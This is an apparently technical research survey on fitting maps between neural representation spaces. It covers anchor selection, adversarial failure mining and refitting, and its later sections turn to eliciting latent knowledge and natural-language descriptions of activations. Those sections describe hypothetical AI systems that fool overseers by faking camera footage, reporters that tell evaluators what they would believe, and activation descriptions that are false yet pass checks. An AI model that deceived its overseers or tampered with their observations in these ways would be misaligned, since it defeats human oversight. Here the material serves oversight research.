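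Go is a poorer match for map fitting. The victim can't tell from a lost game which of its moves was wrong, whereas the target's representation gives the map's error in every coordinate. The adversary can also steer a long game towards a position that the victim misjudges. Both differences make repair harder in Go, so the Go results probably understate how well refitting would work for an affine map. Every anchor used to fit an affine map constrains the same few thousand coefficients per output coordinate, so adding one affects predictions for many other inputs. The Go results are more relevant to large neural maps, which can fit one version of a failure and still get the next one wrong.

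Data collection, like refitting a map, keeps all the earlier data, but people provide the labels and training changes the whole model. Its most useful lesson for maps is that the choice of inputs limits where retraining helps. Even training on 20 rounds of varied, carefully checked failures improved the model only on the kind of text the workers had searched.

The outcomes are hard to compare because researchers tested the models differently. The Go victims would have looked robust if tested only against earlier adversaries, but newly trained adversaries revealed the remaining failures. Nobody ran an equally strong search against the finished distillation students, so distillation, the setting most like a map, has some of the weakest evidence about the worst case.

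## How should the procedure be run so that real progress can be told from moved failures?

Refitting almost always lowers the error on the inputs just added, so one should judge progress by running a new search against the refitted map and checking whether the largest error has fallen. Any 500 extra anchors might have helped as much, so one should also compare the map with others that received the same number of extra anchors chosen in a different way.

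### Do carefully chosen anchors beat random ones?

The simplest alternative to mining is uniform sampling, which picks anchors at random. Farthest-point sampling spreads the anchors out by repeatedly adding the input that is farthest from its nearest existing anchor. Clustering divides the inputs into groups and takes an anchor from the middle of each.

Moschella and colleagues found little difference between uniform sampling, farthest-point sampling and clustering when they used 300 anchors to compare two sets of English word vectors. In one direction, the average overlap between a word's nearest neighbours in the two spaces was 0.34, 0.34 and 0.35 respectively. Choosing only very common words as anchors lowered it to 0.27. With images, farthest-point sampling, which spreads the anchors out, did better than the other two. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes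 first, was 0.37–0.39, compared with 0.27–0.30 for uniform sampling and 0.25–0.27 for clustering.

Chivukula, Wang and Yoon (2026), in *ERA*, made the closest comparison for a fitted map. They trained a small neural network to translate from an open Qwen embedding model to Google's Gemini embedding model, using anchors from five document collections. The scores below compare the documents a translated query retrieves with the target model's own top ten, where 1 is a perfect match.

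| Collection | 400 random | 400 spread-out | 1,000 random | 1,000 spread-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguana (arguments) | 0.361 | 0.568 | 0.563 | 0.670 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.401 | 0.434 | 0.509 | 0.544 |
| NFCorpus (biomedicine) | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.302 | 0.317 |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 0.298 | 0.250 | 0.424 | 0.391 |

On Arguana, 400 anchors spread out by farthest-point sampling were as good as 1,000 random ones. Chivukula and colleagues explain that random sampling wastes anchors on near-duplicates when a collection is heavily clustered. On SciDocs, farthest-point sampling did worse because it picked isolated, unusual documents as anchors. With only 100 anchors, it did worse than random sampling on three of the five collections. Each number comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to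 chance.

Results on related problems are similarly mixed. *DriftXpress* (2026) selects reference images for training an image generator, and reports that a spread-out selection did clearly worse than a random one. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) selects stored examples for estimating a network's uncertainty. Random selection was better with 5,000 to 10,000 examples, and farthest-point sampling was slightly better with 40,000.

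Anchors can be averaged or constructed instead of being single real inputs. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, averaged the representations of five images from each cluster, and these averages worked better than random anchors in almost all their experiments. Maiorca started with 15 known pairs and used optimisation to construct substitutes for a set of 300. Retrieval was at least as good as with the 300 real pairs.

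Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, learned each anchor as a weighted average of many inputs' representations, with the same weights in every model. They also replaced cosine similarity with a measure that rescales each space so that the representations vary equally in every direction. Between pairs of small language models, the correct sentence was the nearest match 82–96% of the time, compared with 0.3–10% with random anchors and cosine similarity.

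Neither change produced this gain on its own. With cosine similarity, learned anchors did about as well as random ones. With random anchors, the new measure often gave lower accuracy than cosine similarity. Learned anchors also don't reduce the number of shared inputs needed, because on images their accuracy levelled off only once the team built them from about 5,000 to 10,000 inputs. A fair baseline would be a ridge map fitted on all those inputs.

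How much careful anchor choice helps therefore depends on the map as well as the collection. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity by how much a network's output changes along the line between two representations. For pairs of autoencoders, results with this measure varied much less across random sets of anchors than results with cosine similarity.

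None of these comparisons includes anchors chosen for their large errors, and the scores are all averages. They show that random anchors are a strong baseline, but they don't show whether mining lowers the worst-case error.

### Choosing inputs where the fit is least determined

Optimal design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose which inputs to measure before seeing any outputs. For a linear map, it uses the leverage defined earlier. Adding x as an anchor multiplies the determinant of F Fᵀ + λI, the matrix that the leverage formula inverts, by 1 + lev(x). A larger determinant means the anchors constrain the map's coefficients more tightly overall. A simple version of optimal design therefore repeatedly adds the input with the highest leverage and updates F.

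The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem shows that, with no penalty, the proportions of anchors that maximise the determinant also minimise the largest leverage over all allowed inputs. With d source coordinates and n anchors, that minimum is about d/n, or about 0.5 for 2,048 coordinates and 4,096 anchors.

Optimal design works better than picking the largest error when adding an anchor can't repair the worst failures. In the earlier example with 100 anchors at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a search for the largest error picks the prompt that repeats one word (error 49, leverage 0.01), and refitting on it makes the map worse on ordinary inputs. Optimal design picks the input at (1, 3) (error 6.01, leverage 9.01), and refitting on it repairs the map in a direction the anchors didn't cover.

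Optimal design does worse when the map has the wrong form. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to v² between 0 and 1, leverage is highest at the two ends, so the design puts half the anchors at 0 and half at 1. The fitted line then has an error of 1/4 at 1/2, no matter how many anchors the design uses. Mining finds that error and can halve it. Optimal design can also waste anchors on a direction that has no effect on the target, where the map was already right.

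For ridge regression, one can combine the two criteria. If the error on x is e, adding x reduces it by

e · lev(x) / (1 + lev(x)).

This is about 0.5 for the repetitive prompt and 5.4 for the input at (1, 3), so it favours the useful anchor. In the v² example with anchors at 0 and 1, it is 1/12 at the midpoint and zero at the ends, so it again favours the better option, the midpoint. But it can still favour a strange input with an arbitrary target value if that input has high leverage.

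### Inputs that cannot be learned

Choosing difficult examples can work worse than choosing at random if many of them are impossible to learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, studied this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They tested eight active learning methods, in which the current model helps decide which examples people label next. Across five models and four datasets, the methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse.

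To find out why, they trained a model on all the data and recorded its confidence in the correct answer to each question throughout training. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence was low and hardly changed. The team inspected 100 of these from each of two datasets, and all belonged to a few recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the picture or knowing facts the picture didn't show. Others had several reasonable answers.

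The active learning methods tended to select these questions. Uncertainty-based methods chose them because the model never became confident about them. A method that selects for variety also chose them, because they differed from the existing training data. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the hardest half of the available questions, active learning needed only a half to a third as many examples as random selection. Removing only the hardest quarter or tenth helped less.

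A search for mapping errors has the same weakness. If the source does not encode colour, the search could return hundreds of collisions between images that differ only in colour.

Mindermann and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, proposed a selection rule that addresses this problem. They train a second model on separate, held-out data and choose the examples with the largest

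reducible loss = current model's loss − held-out model's loss.

Examples score low when the current model has already learned them, because their current loss is small, and when their labels are wrong or ambiguous, because both models do badly on them. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) later applied the idea to choosing which past experiences an agent should train on again. According to the paper, the held-out model can be small, and its estimates improve with more held-out data.

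To apply this to maps, one can split the mined inputs into two halves and fit a reference map on the ordinary anchors plus the first half. The score of an input x in the second half is then

‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖ − ‖T_ref(f(x)) − g(x)‖,

where T is the current map and T_ref is the reference map. Swapping the halves gives scores for the rest. Suppose the current map has an error of 10 on a prompt full of medical abbreviations, and the reference map, fitted on other such prompts, has an error of 3. The reducible error is 7, so prompts of this kind are worth adding. If a red apple has an error of 5 under both maps, its reducible error is zero.

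Near-duplicates should go in the same half, or the reference map will score well only because it was fitted on almost the same input. The score can also be too pessimistic. If only one mined input uses an uncovered direction, the reference map can't learn that direction from the other half, so the input looks unlearnable even though adding it to the fitting data would help.

### Which mined inputs to add

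The tests for the four causes of failure can serve as a filter, in this order:

1. **Abnormal target state.** If g(x) is far outside the target's normal range, leave the input out of the anchors.
2. **Discarded information.** If the input has a collision partner, add both inputs or neither, because adding one pulls the map away from the other. Once a few such pairs show the same missing distinction, more of them won't help.
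3. **Relation too complex.** If a map fitted only on nearby anchors predicts g(x) well, try a more flexible map before adding many inputs of this kind.
4. **Uncovered direction.** If the leverage is high and the input passed the first two tests, add it.

The reducible error can help with inputs that none of these tests explains. Chivukula and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a cruder filter for farthest-point sampling, which is to choose an input at a high percentile of distance instead of the farthest one. A search for disagreement could likewise skip the most extreme errors.

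Another useful check is to measure how far each target representation is from the translated source representations. In *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026) did this after aligning a digit classifier that had never seen a 0 with one that had, and found that the zeros were much farther away than other digits. A mined input that is similarly isolated may call for a different source or a narrower set of allowed inputs.

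The filter should decide only which mined inputs become anchors. Every mined input in the allowed set should stay in the tests, even if no anchor can repair it. Otherwise the reported worst-case error would fall simply because the researcher had removed the worst cases.

If some inputs can't be translated well, a system could detect them and run the target model on them directly. Chivukula and colleagues trained a small network to pick the 20% of queries that most needed this. On SciFact and SciDocs, it picked 11 of the 33 queries where translation did the most damage to search results. Over all five collections, though, it picked 57 of 283, about as many as random selection would.

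### An experiment that could separate the outcomes

The experiment starts with a map fitted on 1,000 ordinary anchors, then fits three more maps, each with 500 extra anchors:

- **Mined:** add the inputs with the largest errors in ten rounds of 50, refitting after each round.
- **Random:** add 500 more ordinary inputs.
- **Spread-out:** add 500 inputs by farthest-point sampling.

Two more maps would be worth adding, one with 500 high-leverage inputs and one with 500 mined inputs that passed the filter. All the maps should have the same form, and the researcher should tune each one's penalty on the same validation inputs.

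Two maps fitted on the same number of anchors can take very different amounts of compute to produce. If the search scores 100,000 prompts to find 500 anchors, it runs both models on all 100,000, and each prompt yields a pair of representations that could have been an anchor. Ridge regression can easily use all of these pairs, so the experiment needs a comparison map fitted on every input the search scored. If that map's worst-case error is as small as that of the map refitted on the 500, selecting the worst inputs didn't help.

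The number of anchors also affects which cause of failure dominates. When Llama-3.2-1B is the source, its representations have 2,048 coordinates, so 1,500 anchors leave many directions uncovered and almost any extra anchor should help. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 ordinary anchors and 5,000 extra ones would show whether mining still helps when coverage is better.

Each map then faces four tests:

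1. **Ordinary inputs** that played no part in fitting or tuning. Report the average error and a high percentile with its confidence bound.
2. **All earlier mined inputs**, grouped by round. Testing the map from each round on the inputs from every round gives a table like the one for Go, and shows whether old failures return.
3. **A fresh search** by the same method, with new starting points or a new collection.
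4. **A fresh search by a different method.** If the mined anchors came from scoring a collection, this could use a language model trained to write prompts that cause large errors.

The word-translation example of Narayanaswamy and colleagues shows why success on the anchors is not enough. They aligned English and French word vectors using 100 anchor words and compared their method with an earlier one, Latent Functional Maps. Both methods ranked the correct translations of two anchor words, "dog" and "house", first. On four words that were not anchors, the earlier method ranked the translation of "forest" fourth and left those of "bird", "horse" and "flower" out of its top ten. The new method ranked the translation of "forest" first, "horse" second, "flower" third and "bird" seventh. Six words are only an illustration, but testing on the two anchor words alone would have shown no difference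 between the methods.

The researcher must run the fresh searches separately against each map. The worst inputs found for one map are not necessarily the worst for another, so testing every map on a single list would make some look better than they are. If the researcher keeps the map from the best round, they should use a separate search to choose that round, because the lowest of ten measured errors is probably low partly by luck. Repeating the whole experiment with at least five random sets of starting anchors would show how much the results vary.

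The next table gives examples of possible results. The first row shows the map before any extra anchors are added. The first column of numbers gives an average error, and the others give largest errors.

| Result | Ordinary inputs | Earlier mined inputs | Fresh search, same method | Fresh search, different method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Progress | 1.0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
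| Moved failures | 1.0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Progress against one search method only | 1.0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Probable error floor | 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overfitting to the mined inputs | 1.8 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Progress alone doesn't show that mining was responsible. If the map with 500 random anchors also reaches 4 in the fresh searches, the improvement came from having more anchors.

The row for an error floor needs a further check, because a strong penalty or a large number of ordinary anchors can also keep the map from changing. For an affine map, the cutting-plane method gives a lower bound, which is the smallest worst-case error that any affine map can achieve on the anchors. If the bound is 9 and fresh searches find errors of 10, there is little room for improvement, assuming the searches found the worst input. If the bound is 2, there may be a lot of room. The same check is useful when failures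 have moved, since a map can fix the old failures and still be close to its floor.

Overfitting is partly a matter of degree. A rise in error on ordinary inputs from 1.0 to 1.1 may be acceptable if the worst-case error falls from 10 to 4. If the rise is larger, giving the mined inputs less weight or filtering them more strictly may help.

### Reporting the search effort

The largest error found depends on how hard one searched. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 starting points lead to an error of about 10 before refitting, and only 1 in 50,000 does afterwards. The worst-case error is the same, but the failure is 1,000 times harder to find with this method. Reporting only the size of the error would hide that improvement.

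A small search could lead the researcher to the opposite mistake, concluding that refitting had removed the remaining failure. With 1,000 starting points, the search would miss that failure about 98% of the time. Every map should therefore get the same search budget, large enough to find rare failures. Plotting the largest error found against the number of model runs would show whether longer searches are still finding larger errors.

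A useful report would give the number of starting points, the number of runs of each model, and the share of starting points that led to an error above a threshold fixed in advance. If none of 50,000 independent starting points leads to such an error, the true share is below about 0.006% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the search method used, and a different method might find such an error quickly.

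How much search effort matters depends on who might cause the failure. For an attacker, search effort is roughly the work an attack takes, so making failures 1,000 times harder to find is valuable even if they remain just as severe. Ordinary users don't search for failures, so for them the more useful number is how often large errors occur on a random sample of real inputs.

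## What if the target's correct representation cannot be observed?

The search for failing inputs needs the target's representation g(x) for every candidate input x. If the target is a network, researchers can compute g(x) by running it. Nobody can record a person's representation, so researchers use the person's answers to questions about x instead. Those answers are unreliable in situations the person misjudges, and with a very capable AI system, these may be the situations that matter most.

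The aim also changes when the target is a person. A faithful map between two networks reproduces the target's mistakes, but with a person, one usually wants the model's knowledge expressed in the person's concepts. The correct g(x) is then what the person should conclude, even if they would conclude something else.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. A trained predictor uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they would rate best.

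Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The footage would look fine, but the predictor could forecast it correctly only if its internal state somehow reflected the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means extracting that information. The proposed tool is a "reporter", a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

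Here the predictor is the source model, its internal state is f(x), and the reporter is the map. The anchors are situations simple enough for people to answer the question with confidence. Two very different reporters can fit them:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's internal state into the person's concepts. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is on the pedestal.
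- The **human simulator** uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The table gives each reporter's answer to the question about the pedestal.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily covering the camera | No | No | No |
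| A thief takes it and fakes the footage perfectly | No | Yes | Yes |

People can judge the first three situations, and both reporters answer them correctly. A search over every situation that people can judge would find no errors in either reporter, so refitting would change nothing, and the human simulator would still be wrong about the perfect fake.

If the search included situations that people misjudge but still used their answers as the reference, it would report the direct translator's correct answer in the last row as a failure. Adding that row as an anchor would then push the map towards the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues note that any human mistakes in the training labels have the same effect, because the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so fits better.

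The predictor may well contain the information needed for the right answer. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that produce identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator can't tell them apart, but the predictor's internal state can differ between them. A correct map can therefore exist even though no reliable label favours it.

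One could instead fit two reporters and search for situations where their answers differ, which does not require g(x). If one were a direct translator and the other a human simulator, this search could find the perfect fake. But nobody would know which answer was right, so the situation could serve as a warning but not as an anchor. If both were human simulators, they would agree on the perfect fake, so the search would not find it.

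### Richer training data

Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to obtain correct labels for harder situations. For each, they looked for a counterexample, a conceivable case in which training could still produce a bad reporter.

**Labels from the person who did the tampering.** A trusted operator runs the building, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but one that imitates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws gets it right. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

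**Labels from people with AI assistants.** Assistants could teach people such facts, and Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest. Even so, training a network may take far fewer resources than gaining the same knowledge through any process that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that adds little to the compute needed to train the predictor, and within that limit people may never learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people would then still miss some attacks.

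**Labels from people who adopt the best model of the world.** An automated search could find the changes that would make people's model of the world best at predicting the footage, and people could adopt them without working through the science. But the best model for prediction may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a model uses to describe the world. People could then predict the footage and still not know how to label the diamond's location.

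The first two strategies make the labellers better informed, and the counterexample to each is a reporter that imitates the better-informed labellers. ARC rejects a strategy if it fails in any conceivable case, because it wants methods that keep working however capable models become. The counterexamples don't show how often the strategies would fail, so a rejected strategy might still work well in practice.

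Because richer data didn't solve the problem in the worst case, Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to favour the direct translator among reporters that fit the labels equally well. ARC offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. One was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief hides the theft by raising a screen that shows old footage, and raises it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two camera frames, so the footage shows nothing unusual. The direct translator reports a theft every time, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", so the penalty would favour the direct translator.

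The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" would barely change its internal state but would reverse the meaning, so the direct translator's answers would have to change suddenly. The earlier bound for near-collisions has the same difficulty, because limiting how steep a map can be may rule out the correct one.

### When ratings can correct a person's mistakes

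Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, prove that in some cases a person's ratings of an AI system's behaviour contain enough information to correct the errors in those ratings. They infer only how much the person values each feature of the behaviour, not a full map into the person's concepts. They face the same obstacle, though, because nobody has correct ratings for the cases the person misjudged.

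In this model, a behaviour x has a vector λ(x) of feature strengths, and a person has a vector R of weights on those features. The true value of x to the person is λ(x)·R. The person may believe x has different feature strengths, ε(x), and so rates it as ε(x)·R. The researcher knows λ, ε and the ratings, and wants to find the true values.

The ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour if each true vector λ(x) is a linear combination of the believed vectors of the rated cases. The value of x is then the same combination of those cases' ratings, by the earlier spanning argument for linear maps.

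In a simplified version of one of their examples, the two features are whether a program has a security flaw and whether it works. Suppose the person's weights are −5 for a flaw and 2 for working, but the researcher doesn't know these weights.

| Program | True features | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: works, hidden flaw | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| B: works, no flaw | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 |
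| C: works, obvious flaw | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −3 |

The ratings of A and B show only that the weight for working is 2. The weight for a flaw could be anything, including +5, which would reward insecure code. With C added, the two weights must sum to −3, so the weight for a flaw is −5. The true value of A is therefore −3, even though the person rated it 2 and nobody judged it correctly.

The correction depends on knowing that the person missed the flaw in A. A researcher who assumed the person had noticed it would conclude from A and B that flaws don't matter at all.

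In practice, nobody has a complete list of the features a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that a larger set of features, such as those inside an AI model, can replace this list if there is a linear function that converts them into the person's features. The function must work for both the true features and the believed ones, but the researcher doesn't need to find it. If the rated cases also satisfy the spanning condition in the larger set, any weights that reproduce all the ratings give the correct value for every behaviour.

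Linearity lets a few ratings determine the value of cases that nobody has rated. Suppose the person also gives a separate weight to the combination of the two features, which applies to programs that both work and have a flaw. The three ratings then determine only that the weight for a flaw and the weight for the combination sum to −5, so the value of a flawed program that doesn't work remains unknown. One can treat the combination as a third feature, but this requires at least one more suitable case, and a relation with many such combinations would require many more.

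Using a model's features also makes the spanning condition harder to meet, because there are more directions to cover. The transistor attack could be one of these directions. If no rated case involves anything that people recognise as such an attack, their ratings don't determine its value. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to supply both the features and the estimates of what people believe, but they present this as a preliminary proposal and haven't tested it.

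### The 2026 impossibility result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) proves that feedback on an AI system's answers can't guarantee honesty. The paper describes the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The system observes some of them and answers questions about others. An honest answer is the value the system considers most probable. During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess.

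The human simulator becomes an "evaluation simulator", which always gives the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that maximises the reward is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

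The second result holds because both kinds of system receive the full reward during training. A training method that does not favour one system over another when they behave equally well could produce either kind.

The proof assumes that the developers and the system share variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them, so it sets ontology mismatch aside. The problem therefore remains even if the model has a variable that means exactly "the diamond is on the pedestal". The result doesn't establish what an honest answer would be if the model had no such variable.

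Indifference is the more debatable assumption. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem leaves open whether they favour honest systems or could be made to. It also gives no probability for the bad outcome. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, for feedback that doesn't depend on behaviour alone.

Lang and Forré recover the right values despite the evaluator's mistakes because they treat the ratings as evidence and correct them using knowledge of what the person believed. The first result does not contradict theirs, because Friedl and colleagues consider training that rewards the evaluator's judgement directly, which in the example would reward program A as much as program B.

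### Describing activations in words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary language by training two models together. The first describes an activation vector, and the second tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered vector is close to the original, so nobody has to supply a correct description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the descriptions also became more informative during training.

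Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed a similar method and tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Chalnev generated a description of each of 1,000 activations and converted it back into a vector. The original activation nearest to that vector was the right one 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good.

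The descriptions were often wrong in their details. In a story where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. When the model was given problems such as "4 * 7 =", the descriptions mostly mentioned numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer. Yet for problems of medium difficulty, a linear probe could recover the first digit of the answer from the same activations every time.

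Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully. The second model recovered a vector from each description, and the description was scored by how close that vector was to the true activation. The original description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against versions of itself with one false claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it scored higher only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 conversations the difference could be chance. The altered descriptions still identified the right activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the originals.

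This was a favourable test, because the judge had access to the true activation, which a human reader would not have. It covered only claims checkable against the conversation, so it doesn't show how accurate the descriptions are about a model's plans or intentions.

Training can even reward descriptions that are almost entirely false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) prepared one pair of models with ordinary descriptions of texts and another with deliberately false ones, then trained both pairs to recover activations. The second pair recovered almost as much of the variance as the first (68% versus 70%), although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The first pair's share of plausible claims also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. The experiment used a small model. Anthropic's descriptions for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate,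 with 64% of claims about a text's theme and 24% of claims about details judged plausible.

A map between two networks can pass a retrieval test in the same way, by producing vectors that are inaccurate but still closer to the right representation than to any other. Measuring the distance to g(x) reveals this error, but there is no known correct description to compare descriptions against. Searching for the largest round-trip error would find activations that the descriptions fail to identify, and refitting on them could fix that. The search would not find false claims that have little effect on the recovered vector.

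One alternative is to test what a description implies about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suspected that the model first represented "Texas" internally. When they replaced that part of its internal state with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This kind of test can refute a false description without anyone having to judge the internal state directly.

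Šekrst and Geld argue that such tests are least conclusive in the cases where people most want to use them. Suppose a model's internal state is described as a belief that someone is testing it. Changing that state might change the model's behaviour as expected, but so might changing a state that only represents that the prompt looks artificial.

Denamganaï proposes creating the internal state deliberately, for example by steering a model into one of two known states while leaving the conversation unchanged. Researchers would then know which description was correct and could search for failures again, but only among states they know how to create.
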